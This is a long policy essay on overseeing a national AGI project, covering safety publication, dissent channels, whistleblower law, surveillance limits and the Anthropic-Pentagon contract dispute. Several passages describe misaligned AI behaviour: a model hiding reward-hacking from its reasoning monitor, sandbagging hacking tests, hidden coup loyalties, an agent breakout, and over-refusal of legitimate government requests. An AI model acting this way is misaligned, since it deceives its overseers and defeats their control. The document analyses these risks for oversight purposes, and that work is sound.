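**Publication by default.** Researchers could submit each safety paper to the project's security office and publish it unless the office objected within 30 days. From 1948, the US Atomic Energy Commission similarly let laboratory directors release reports in listed fields if they found no restricted data in them. In 1949, its laboratories released more than half of their technical papers this way, without formal review. The Army had done the opposite in 1946, blocking anything that its guide did not expressly list as unclassified, until scientists complained.

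A security office could get around the deadline by objecting to every paper. The rule should therefore require the office to identify the sentences that would do harm, explain why, and release the rest.

Someone has to settle disputed cases. In 1946, the head of the organization that produced a document reviewed it along with an expert in the field, and if they disagreed, a senior scientist decided. The following year, about 120 scientists and engineers examined some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. An AGI project could have a review panel of two of its own scientists, a security officer, and two outside experts who hold clearances and receive no funding from the project.

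The panel needs outsiders because the project would otherwise be judging its own mistakes. In 1947 and 1948, Atomic Energy Commission officials withheld documents about radiation experiments on people for reasons that included "public relations" and "legal suits". A president could still overrule the panel, but Congress could require the president to give written reasons within a week.

**Sharing with allies.** The project could send its findings to foreign government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The United States, Britain and Canada began meeting in 1947 to agree on which shared atomic secrets to release. Wider technical exchange between the Americans and the British shrank in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, was exposed as a Soviet spy. Sharing findings with allies lets independent reviewers check them but does nothing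 to prevent an accident in China, so it cannot replace publication.

**Incident summaries.** When a full paper reveals too much, the project could publish a short account of what went wrong. For Google's finding, this might be enough:

A penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often but took more of them. Developers who monitor a model's reasoning should check that penalties cannot affect it.

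Such a summary omits the model's name and all figures, but another developer can still learn from it what to look for. The project should have to publish it within, say, 60 days, because otherwise it could wait until the warning was useless. Readers can't check the summary against the secret report, so the panel should confirm that the two match.

### Objections to publishing

**Safety methods can raise capability.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and a rival would have wanted to copy it. This is a good reason to treat training techniques more cautiously than failure reports. The Smyth Report's one-year test is a starting point, but a year is too long here. If the project leads its rival by 6 to 12 months, publishing a technique that the rival would need a year to rediscover could erase the whole lead. The panel might instead release techniques that a competent team would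 find within about two months.

**Publication exposes weaknesses.** Attackers could exploit a flaw in a model's monitoring, and future models might learn from published papers how their overseers test them. Software companies have a similar problem with security flaws, and often ask researchers to wait about 90 days before publishing so that the flaw can be fixed first. The decision is harder when nobody can fix the flaw, because publishing it helps attackers but could also warn other developers who may be about to build systems with the same flaw. The panel could publish the general danger and withhold the method of attack, much as the Energy Department discloses that nuclear weapons have fire-resistant parts but keeps weapon designs secret.

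**Publication sometimes helps a rival catch up.** After the Second World War the United States published its wartime radar research, which was of "enormous benefit" to universities and industry at home and abroad, including in the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). But those papers explained how to make radar work, whereas a report on how training can go wrong mostly helps a rival avoid mistakes. That may still save the rival time, since a developer that does not repeat Google's mistake does not have to redo the training run.

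The model itself is the secret most worth protecting. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* quotes Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on protecting model weights, as saying that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to the full weights of the best models. A project could therefore let some alignment researchers work outside the secure site on models that are already public.

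Rival companies already collaborate openly on such research. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, set out a way to measure which training pressures make bad traits more common. A state project could publish work like this with little risk. But some failures may appear only in the most advanced models, and findings about those failures would be the ones other developers most need and officials are most reluctant to release.

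## Dissent and whistleblowing in classified work

If a secret project refuses to publish or believe a dangerous finding, the staff who found it may be the only people who know about the danger. People worried about AI safety therefore want staff to have a safe way to disagree, but "a dissent channel" can mean several things.

A researcher might think a new model is failing its hacking tests on purpose, while their manager disagrees. A reporting channel would let the researcher send a memo to senior officials, who would not have to act on it. A resolution procedure would require someone to investigate the claim and give a reasoned decision. Whistleblower protection would forbid the project from punishing the researcher for taking the claim outside the management chain, such as to an inspector general or a congressional committee. A project could have a good reporting channel and still fire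 people for using it, so the safety condition should explicitly require a resolution procedure and legal protection.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure for resolving disputes, because the most important ones in an AGI project will probably be technical. The main model is the procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors.

### How the NRC settles a disagreement

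The NRC created its differing professional opinion process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. It covers positions that the agency has already adopted, while a separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts. Under the current directive, which the NRC (2023) approved that July, a case goes through these steps:

1. The dissenter, who may be an employee or a contractor, normally talks to a supervisor first. If that fails, the dissenter submits a form explaining what is wrong with the agency's position and what could happen if it stays the same.
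2. A dissenter who wants to stay unnamed can give an unsigned form to a manager or to the official who runs the process. That person becomes a surrogate and passes messages between the dissenter and everyone else.
3. The official who runs the process has 10 business days to check that the case qualifies, and another 10 to try for a quick settlement.
4. The agency then has 10 business days to choose a panel, normally of three people. One should come from a list that the dissenter supplies. None should have authority over the dissenter, and the chair should if possible come from outside the dissenter's chain of command.
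5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the dissenter, examines records, interviews staff and reports within 75 business days.
6. A senior manager gives a decision, with reasons, within 30 business days.
7. An employee can appeal to the agency's top career official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. A contractor cannot appeal.

The senior manager is normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document, and can reject the panel's conclusions. If an AGI project copied this rule, the head of the model team might decide complaints about the model. Giving the decision to the safety authority's board would be better.

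The Energy Department has a similar process with two improvements, according to POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a July 2020 study of dissent channels at six agencies. A manager who wants to depart from the panel's advice needs approval from a senior official, and contractors can appeal. The right to appeal would matter a great deal in an AGI project at one of the department's laboratories, where contractors would do most of the work.

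The NRC's time limits above add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks, and they are only goals. An appeal can take another 15 weeks. The 2026 breakout at OpenAI unfolded much faster. The directive allows urgent cases to move faster, but an AGI project would need a fast track with a fixed limit, perhaps ten days, for any danger that could arise before the next checkpoint.

The NRC's rule on disputed documents is also worth copying. When staff send the commissioners a document that a colleague has formally disputed, they must attach the case file. If an AGI project had to attach every relevant dissent to its safety case, the researcher's doubts about the hacking tests would reach the board even if a panel had rejected them.

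### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, is only a way to report disagreement. Messages go to the secretary of state's policy planning staff. Before the department formally created the channel in April 1972, the chair of a staff forum objected that nobody would have to act on the messages (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023).

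The table draws on the NRC's directive and POGO's study.

| | NRC differing professional opinion | State Department Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Almost any position the agency has adopted | Foreign policy |
| Open to contractors | Yes | No |
| Who examines the dissent | A panel, normally of three | Policy planning staff |
| What the dissenter gets | A reasoned decision | A reply, usually within 60 days |
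| Publication | Possible if the dissenter asks | The department resists release for 25 years |
| Average use | About 3 cases a year (2010–2018) | 5 to 10 messages a year |

The reply may not engage with the argument. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, does not recall getting a formal response. He heard informally, much later, that his memo had merit but not enough to change the policy. But David Holmes's 2013 message about overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan led the department to rethink its approach to the region.

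An AGI project could send technical disputes, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, to a panel that examines the evidence. A panel cannot settle whether the United States should be racing China, so disputes about strategy could instead go through a reporting channel that sends copies of reports to Congress.

### Who uses these channels, and what happens to them

Dissent sometimes works. In 2019 an NRC employee who had objected to the agency's position on reactor fuel lost at first, but appealed and got the agency to clarify its policies. But few people use either channel. Some former officials told POGO that this may be because staff can raise most disagreements informally.

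Surveys of NRC staff suggest that fear is also a reason. In 2016, every respondent who had filed a differing opinion reported bad consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. Staff file only about three a year, so there cannot have been many such respondents, and their reports do not prove retaliation. The agency-wide surveys are better evidence. In 2015, 20 per cent of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15 per cent of staff said they would use the process to raise a safety concern. The NRC exists to keep reactors safe and does most of its work in the open, so a secret, hurried project would probably do worse.

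Rules against retaliation have had little effect on senior people. Under the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, anyone who retaliates against a user of the Dissent Channel faces discipline. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose one of her decisions. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and she was reprimanded but kept her job.

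Taking a concern outside the agency can go worse for an employee than raising it internally. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent congressional offices an unclassified report on the risk that a dam failure could flood a reactor. His superiors complained to the agency's inspector general, who referred Criscione to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The prosecutor declined the case, and Criscione stayed at the agency.

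Even an unsuccessful dissent leaves a record that legislators can request. In a September 2026 letter, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, two senior Democrats on the appropriations committees, asked the NRC for every differing opinion and non-concurrence about its current rewrite of nuclear safety rules (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The executive may resist such requests. When a House committee subpoenaed a diplomat's dissent about Cyprus in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded it to accept a text that mixed pieces of the memo with other material. A law creating an AGI project should entitle its oversight committee to the original documents.

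### What the law gives people with clearances

The main federal whistleblower law covers most civil servants but excludes the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies. A civil servant working on AGI at the Energy Department would therefore have more protection than one at the NSA. Even at the Energy Department, the law would not protect someone who gave classified information to a newspaper. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles retaliation complaints, told POGO it was "untested" whether the law covers the use of a dissent channel.

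Intelligence staff and contractors have had a way to bring complaints to Congress since 1998. They can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a breach of the law, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can approach the committees directly, after notifying the agency and following its instructions for protecting secrets. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count as urgent concerns, and a project director might try to describe an argument over safety tests as one.

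President Obama banned retaliation in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which the 1998 law had not done. The directive also bars agencies from withdrawing a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure. An employee who complains of retaliation and gets no help from the agency can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. Congress wrote much of the directive into law in 2014 and extended it to intelligence contractors in 2018. The defence authorization act for 2013 protects other federal contractors but excludes intelligence work. Intelligence staff still generally cannot sue over retaliation, because Congress left enforcement to the president.

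The biggest gap in protection for dissenters is the security clearance. The Navy refused one to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, and then dismissed him because his job required it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could not examine whether the refusal was justified. An agency may therefore have to prove very little if it removes a researcher by withdrawing their clearance, even though it may need evidence of poor work to fire them for that reason. If the government had absorbed the leading AI companies, the researcher might have nowhere else to do the same job.

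The court's ruling allows Congress to provide otherwise. An AGI law could let an official outside the project review any clearance decision against someone with an open complaint. The law could also keep that person on full pay until the review ended.

### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

In July 2019 President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. An intelligence official who heard about the call complained on 12 August to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent and passed it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August.

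Maguire should have sent the complaint to Congress within seven days. Instead his office consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the president's call was not an intelligence activity and that the law did not require Maguire to forward the complaint.

Atkinson could not reveal the complaint's contents, but on 9 September he told the intelligence committees that it existed. Adam Schiff, the House committee's chairman, issued a subpoena, and journalists found out what the complaint was about. The administration gave it to Congress on 25 September, 44 days after it was filed, although the law allowed only 21.

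The blockage ended because Atkinson alerted Congress, the opposing party controlled the House, and reporters could find people who knew about the call. A complaint about a secret AI model might have none of these advantages. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is urgent, which should prevent the Justice Department from overruling them again. But the law still covers only intelligence activities, so Congress would have to extend it to cover an AGI project at the Energy Department.

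The people involved also suffered consequences for it. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020, and in March 2025 he withdrew the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower. A federal judge blocked that withdrawal in December 2025, partly because the government had not assessed Zaid individually, so *Egan* does not rule out every challenge to a clearance decision.

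### Dangers that nobody can specify

Many American laws protect people who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A federal appeals court interpreted the phrase in 2008 in the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who had told a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep the public safe. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A danger that would arise only in speculative conditions does not qualify.

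A warning that a future model might escape human control describes a very severe harm whose likelihood and timing are unknown. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts disagree widely about AI risks, so the project's lawyers could easily find an expert who would call the danger speculative. An OpenAI employee might have noticed in June 2026 that nobody was running the company's reasoning monitor on its hacking tests. That was a serious gap, but the employee could not have said which company the agents would attack, or when.

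A proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse cites would protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Existing laws require a reasonable belief that a substantial and specific danger exists. Under the proposal, the employee would only have to show that the disclosure was a sensible way to reduce the risk.

That standard is so broad that someone who thought the whole project was reckless could use it to justify publishing almost any of its secrets. It would be safer to apply it only to reports made to people with the right clearances, and to keep a stricter test for public disclosure.

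Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It does not appear to have passed either house. The bill would let AI workers report security flaws, breaches of the law and unaddressed dangers, either to their employer or to federal officials and Congress. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, whatever their confidentiality agreements said. But the bill keeps the requirement that a danger be "substantial and specific". Its sponsors also wrote it for companies, so it might cover a contractor's staff on a government project but probably not the government's own employees.

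### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said on 9 October that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company was no more specific.

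The researchers gave a different account in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that how the company had communicated about the firings would discourage others from speaking freely.

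Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share more than company policy allows.

In a classified project, researchers who sent METR the wrong document could be committing a crime. The project could suspend their clearances the same day and keep its reasons secret. They could not safely publish their side until government reviewers had checked it for secrets, so the public might never learn about the safety dispute. Peter Van Buren, a diplomat who submitted a critical book for such a review, heard nothing within the required 30 days. After the book came out in 2011, the State Department suspended his clearance.

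If the law covered the project, the researchers would gain the right to take their case to an inspector general and the intelligence committees. But they would still face an argument over what they were allowed to share and with whom. Congress could settle most of that in advance by listing the people staff may show anything relevant to safety, such as the board, its on-site examiners, the inspector general and the oversight committee's cleared staff. Sharing such information with anyone on the list through a secure channel would never count as mishandling it.

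### Leaks and sabotage

Security officials have good reasons to worry about these channels. A file of complaints about a model's weaknesses would be very useful to a foreign spy, and each panel increases the number of people who have read it. Dissent Channel messages about Syria in 2016 and Trump's travel ban in 2017 both reached the press. A spy on the staff could also file a complaint and nominate an accomplice to the panel, so dissenters should choose panel members from a pool the safety authority has already vetted.

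Blocking internal dissent can lead to leaks, because people who are ignored internally may go to the press. The State Department created its dissent channel partly because leaks were increasing, and one of its senior officials said he wanted to keep dissent "in the house". There is little evidence on whether the channel worked.

Sabotage is easier to limit because a complaint need not stop any work, except when someone uses the emergency right to halt a training run. The NRC expects dissenters to carry out decisions they dispute, and it refuses to reopen a settled issue without significant new information. NASA usually puts a disputed decision on hold, but managers can proceed if they accept responsibility for the risk. An AGI project could use NASA's rule but let the board decide whether to proceed.

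Complaints also take up experts' time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) argues that the NRC should hear differing views without "consuming disproportionate resources". But if three panel members each spent a quarter of their time on a case for 15 weeks, the case would take about 11 weeks of full-time work for one person. Three such cases a year would take less than one full-time employee's time.

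The hardest case is a researcher whose complaint every authorised recipient has ignored. Governments are unlikely to protect a researcher who then publishes the project's secrets, but they might accept a rule based on what Atkinson did in 2019. The inspector general would have to tell the oversight committee about any serious complaint still unresolved after 30 days. The notice would give only the date and the severity of the alleged danger, so it would be of little use to a spy but would tell the committee enough to demand the file.

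## Bans on domestic surveillance and political use

The leaders of an AGI project would usually want to hear that a model might escape their control, even if they disliked the delay. They have less reason to welcome limits on using it against their own country's people, because they might be the ones who want to do so. People worried about abuse therefore ask for a ban on:

- mass surveillance, meaning the collection or analysis of information about large numbers of residents whom nobody suspects of anything in particular
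- targeting of opponents, meaning investigation, hacking or harassment of people because of their politics
- manipulation of elections, whether by deceiving voters, keeping them from voting or tampering with the count
- replacement of officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order with AI systems that would obey it

A ban on mass surveillance can easily cover too much. A tax agency that uses a fraud model to check every return is analysing the data of millions of innocent people, and few of them mind. The ban could allow listed purposes, such as detecting tax fraud, and forbid combining records into profiles of where people go, whom they meet and what they believe. It has to cover analysis as well as collection, because governments already hold or can buy much of the data.

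Banning the replacement of officials and soldiers with AI is awkward because automating any one job is usually harmless. A more practical rule would list the jobs that only people may do, such as making arrests, commanding troops and certifying election results.

### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

The most serious worry is that a leader could use the system to seize power or keep it illegally. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organization Forethought, argues that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy.

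Even dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and enough refusals can defeat an order. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to parliament. A commander later testified that the president had told him to drag the legislators out and that he had not obeyed. The legislators voted against martial law within three hours.

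Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him or her. The leaders of an AI project could give a system a hidden loyalty, so that military robots, for example, pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. The people who deployed the robots would have helped the plotters without knowing it. Or a few senior officials could keep the strongest system to themselves and use its superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, instead of recruiting experts who might refuse or talk.

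Automating only some roles could help a plot succeed, even if armies consist mostly of people for years to come. Suppose a plan needs 20 willing officials, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 12 per cent. If AI replaces 17 of them, the chance rises to about 73 per cent. Real officials influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

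The study recommends that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

A single state project would conflict with the last of these because it might leave no independent providers. Congress could partly make up for this by giving the courts, its own committees and the safety authority direct access to the project's strongest model, so they could use it to examine what the executive was doing. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that auditors looking for hidden loyalties would also need the weights and training data.

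### What existing American law leaves open

The US Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search a home or tap a phone. But the Supreme Court decided in the 1970s that people lose most of this protection for records they give to a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception: the government needs a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the decision applied to location data it bought from commercial brokers.

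Between 1967 and 1973, the National Security Agency secretly monitored the international communications of about 1,650 Americans, including Martin Luther King and Senator Frank Church. Church later led a Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, and Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The act requires officials to persuade a special court that an American is probably an agent of a foreign power before tapping that person's communications inside the country for intelligence purposes. Officials cannot rely only on the person's political speech to show this.

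The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, though its judges required changes to many others. The executive branch has also secretly bypassed the act that created the court, as it did after the attacks of September 2001.

Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' messages without an individual order for each person. This also captures messages from the Americans they write to. A court opinion released in 2023 said an FBI analyst had searched the collection for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign activity. An AI system could have read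 and summarized everything the search returned.

**Limits on military policing.** The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the administration had broken the act by using troops in Los Angeles to block traffic and control crowds. An appeals court put the ruling on hold within days. The act does not restrict civilian agencies, so it would not stop the FBI from using an AGI system for police work. The armed forces may also pass information to the police.

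**The 2024 national security framework.** In October 2024 President Biden's administration issued rules for AI in defence and intelligence. They forbade agencies to use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- suppress free speech unlawfully
- infer someone's politics or religion from biometric data alone
- remove human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons

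The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an official who wants to track a protester needs only one other reason. The framework was also a presidential policy, which a later president can replace, and it probably has little force today. In January 2025, Trump ordered a review of actions taken under Biden's main AI order, which had called for a national security policy. Since January 2026, Pentagon policy has required "any lawful use" clauses in the department's AI contracts.

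None of these limits directly covers election manipulation. The Hatch Act restricts political activity by federal employees but exempts the president and vice president.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a supplier could set limits beyond those in law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but its terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These "red lines" existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

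In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept its two red lines, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. He also argued that existing law "was not written to address" some of the surveillance that AI makes possible.

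An American raid in January 2026 added to the distrust. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

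On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential to it in the second. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

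The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

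Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California court sided with the company. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three appeals judges sided with the Pentagon.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 law on sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law on manipulation by "any person" |
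| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, the Pentagon had no good reason to expect sabotage | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |

The courts also assessed the technical danger differently. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic could not change or switch off a model the Pentagon already had. The D.C. Circuit put more weight on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped some government users from completing tasks. The Pentagon would also need new versions, and Anthropic would shape how each one behaved.

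Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deception and sabotage, but not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The California ruling went against the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse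 (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it, because since 2018 the full court has reversed several panel rulings that favoured the executive.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's central complaint was that a company wanted a veto over military decisions. The principle behind this is good, since voters cannot remove a chief executive, and another supplier might impose limits that most voters would hate. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to a red line if the Pentagon called in real time, which would be hard to do during a battle.

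But a company that refuses to sell something does not overrule the buyer if the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If a state project had absorbed the leading laboratories, there might be no other supplier, and a vendor's refusal would come much closer to a veto.

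Anthropic's position rests on a different principle, that legality is a weak limit when the law is out of date. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If he was right, a contract for all lawful uses would already rule out such surveillance, but government lawyers may not count the analysis of data that an agency has bought as mass surveillance.

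Cost used to limit this kind of analysis even where the law did not. If an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's purchased records into a profile, profiling 260 million adults would take a full year of work by 130,000 analysts. If an AI system could do it for 10 cents a person, the total would be $26 million.

Congress could satisfy both principles by writing the red lines into a statute. Elected politicians would then set the limits, and the limits would apply to whoever ran the model. A contract term is a reasonable stopgap, but a state project that trains its own model has no outside vendor to insist on one.

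### Testing the safeguards on one order

Suppose a White House aide tells the project to search for foreign influence on an opposition senator who is likely to run for president. The model would use location data the government has bought and messages it has already collected from foreigners. The order is secret, and the Justice Department has concluded in a memo that it is lawful.

Existing law would probably not stop this. The aide is not asking for a new wiretap, so the surveillance court might never hear about it. The senator would not know about it either, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to monitor them. Congress could require a court order before any AI system profiles an officeholder, candidate, judge or journalist, and have an outside lawyer argue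 against each request. Profiling the senator without one would then be clearly illegal, but somebody would still have to find out about it.

A contract term like Anthropic's would be even weaker, because the company would not see the order. Claude Gov, the version built for national security users, recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the company found out about the order and objected, it could lose its government business.

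**The model itself.** Secrecy does not hide an order from the model that has to carry it out. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should obey core constitutional and criminal law and refuse illegal instructions. They argue that nobody has to translate the law into code, because current models can read and reason about legal texts. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents.

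The order is arguably legal, so a model that defers to government lawyers would accept the memo and start work. If the model followed its own reading of the law, the people who trained it would be deciding what the law means, which is close to what Hegseth complained about. One way around this is to train the model to refuse any task about a protected person unless it can verify a judge's digital signature. Judges would then decide the legal question, and the model would only have to recognize which tasks are about protected people.

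The model might fail to refuse if the aide split the work into small requests or gave the senator a code name. A model can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Developers should train the model only to decline, never to sabotage the work or resist being switched off. Otherwise this safeguard would make loss of control more likely.

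Whoever holds the weights can also train the refusals away, usually with far less compute than the original training took. To detect this, the safety authority could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The authority's examiners could then check that the model in use still matches the fingerprint.

A second body, such as the special inspector general described earlier, could keep a record of every request. The project's computers would run a task only after sending that body a copy of the request. Each entry in the record would contain a code calculated from the previous entry, so deleting or changing an entry would cause a mismatch that is easy to detect.

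The inspector general would probably learn of the order within hours and would only have to decide whether to alert the oversight committee, not whether the order was legal. But a busy project might make millions of requests a day, so the inspector general would need software to pick out the sensitive ones. The log could become a file on the senator, so it should contain the requests but not the results. The president could also fire the inspector general, so a court should hold a second copy of the log.

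The project could require several people to approve any task about a protected person. The choice of approvers matters more than their number. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr ordered the FBI to get his approval before investigating a presidential candidate, but an attorney general is a presidential appointee. Suppose three such appointees must all agree, and each independently approves 80 per cent of improper requests. About half of those requests would get through. Adding a judge who independently approves only 10 per cent would reduce that to about 5 per cent.

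A judge could be one of the approvers, since judges already issue warrants, but a member of Congress could not, because the Supreme Court does not let Congress take part in carrying out the law. Approval could also happen before the model starts work, whereas an inspector reading the log might learn of the request only after the aide had the profile. But approval and inspection both depend on someone recognizing that the task concerns the senator, so the inspector general should regularly submit disguised requests to see whether the model and the software catch them.

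## Assurances to rival states

Limits on domestic use protect a country's own people but not rival states, which might fear an AGI system precisely because it obeys a foreign government. An assurance is a promise to a rival, backed by evidence, that it will not be harmed if it shows restraint, which here mainly means not attacking the project.

An assurance is a statement to a rival state about what will happen to it if it leaves the AGI project alone and the project succeeds. If Chinese officials were considering a cyberattack on an American project, the United States could give China such an assurance. It could also threaten to retaliate (deterrence), propose that both countries limit what they build (arms control), or offer China some of the income or technology (benefit sharing). Deterrence also needs assurance. As Schelling pointed out, a threat to shoot someone who takes another step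 works only if that person expects to be safe after stopping.

### Why a national project alarms rivals

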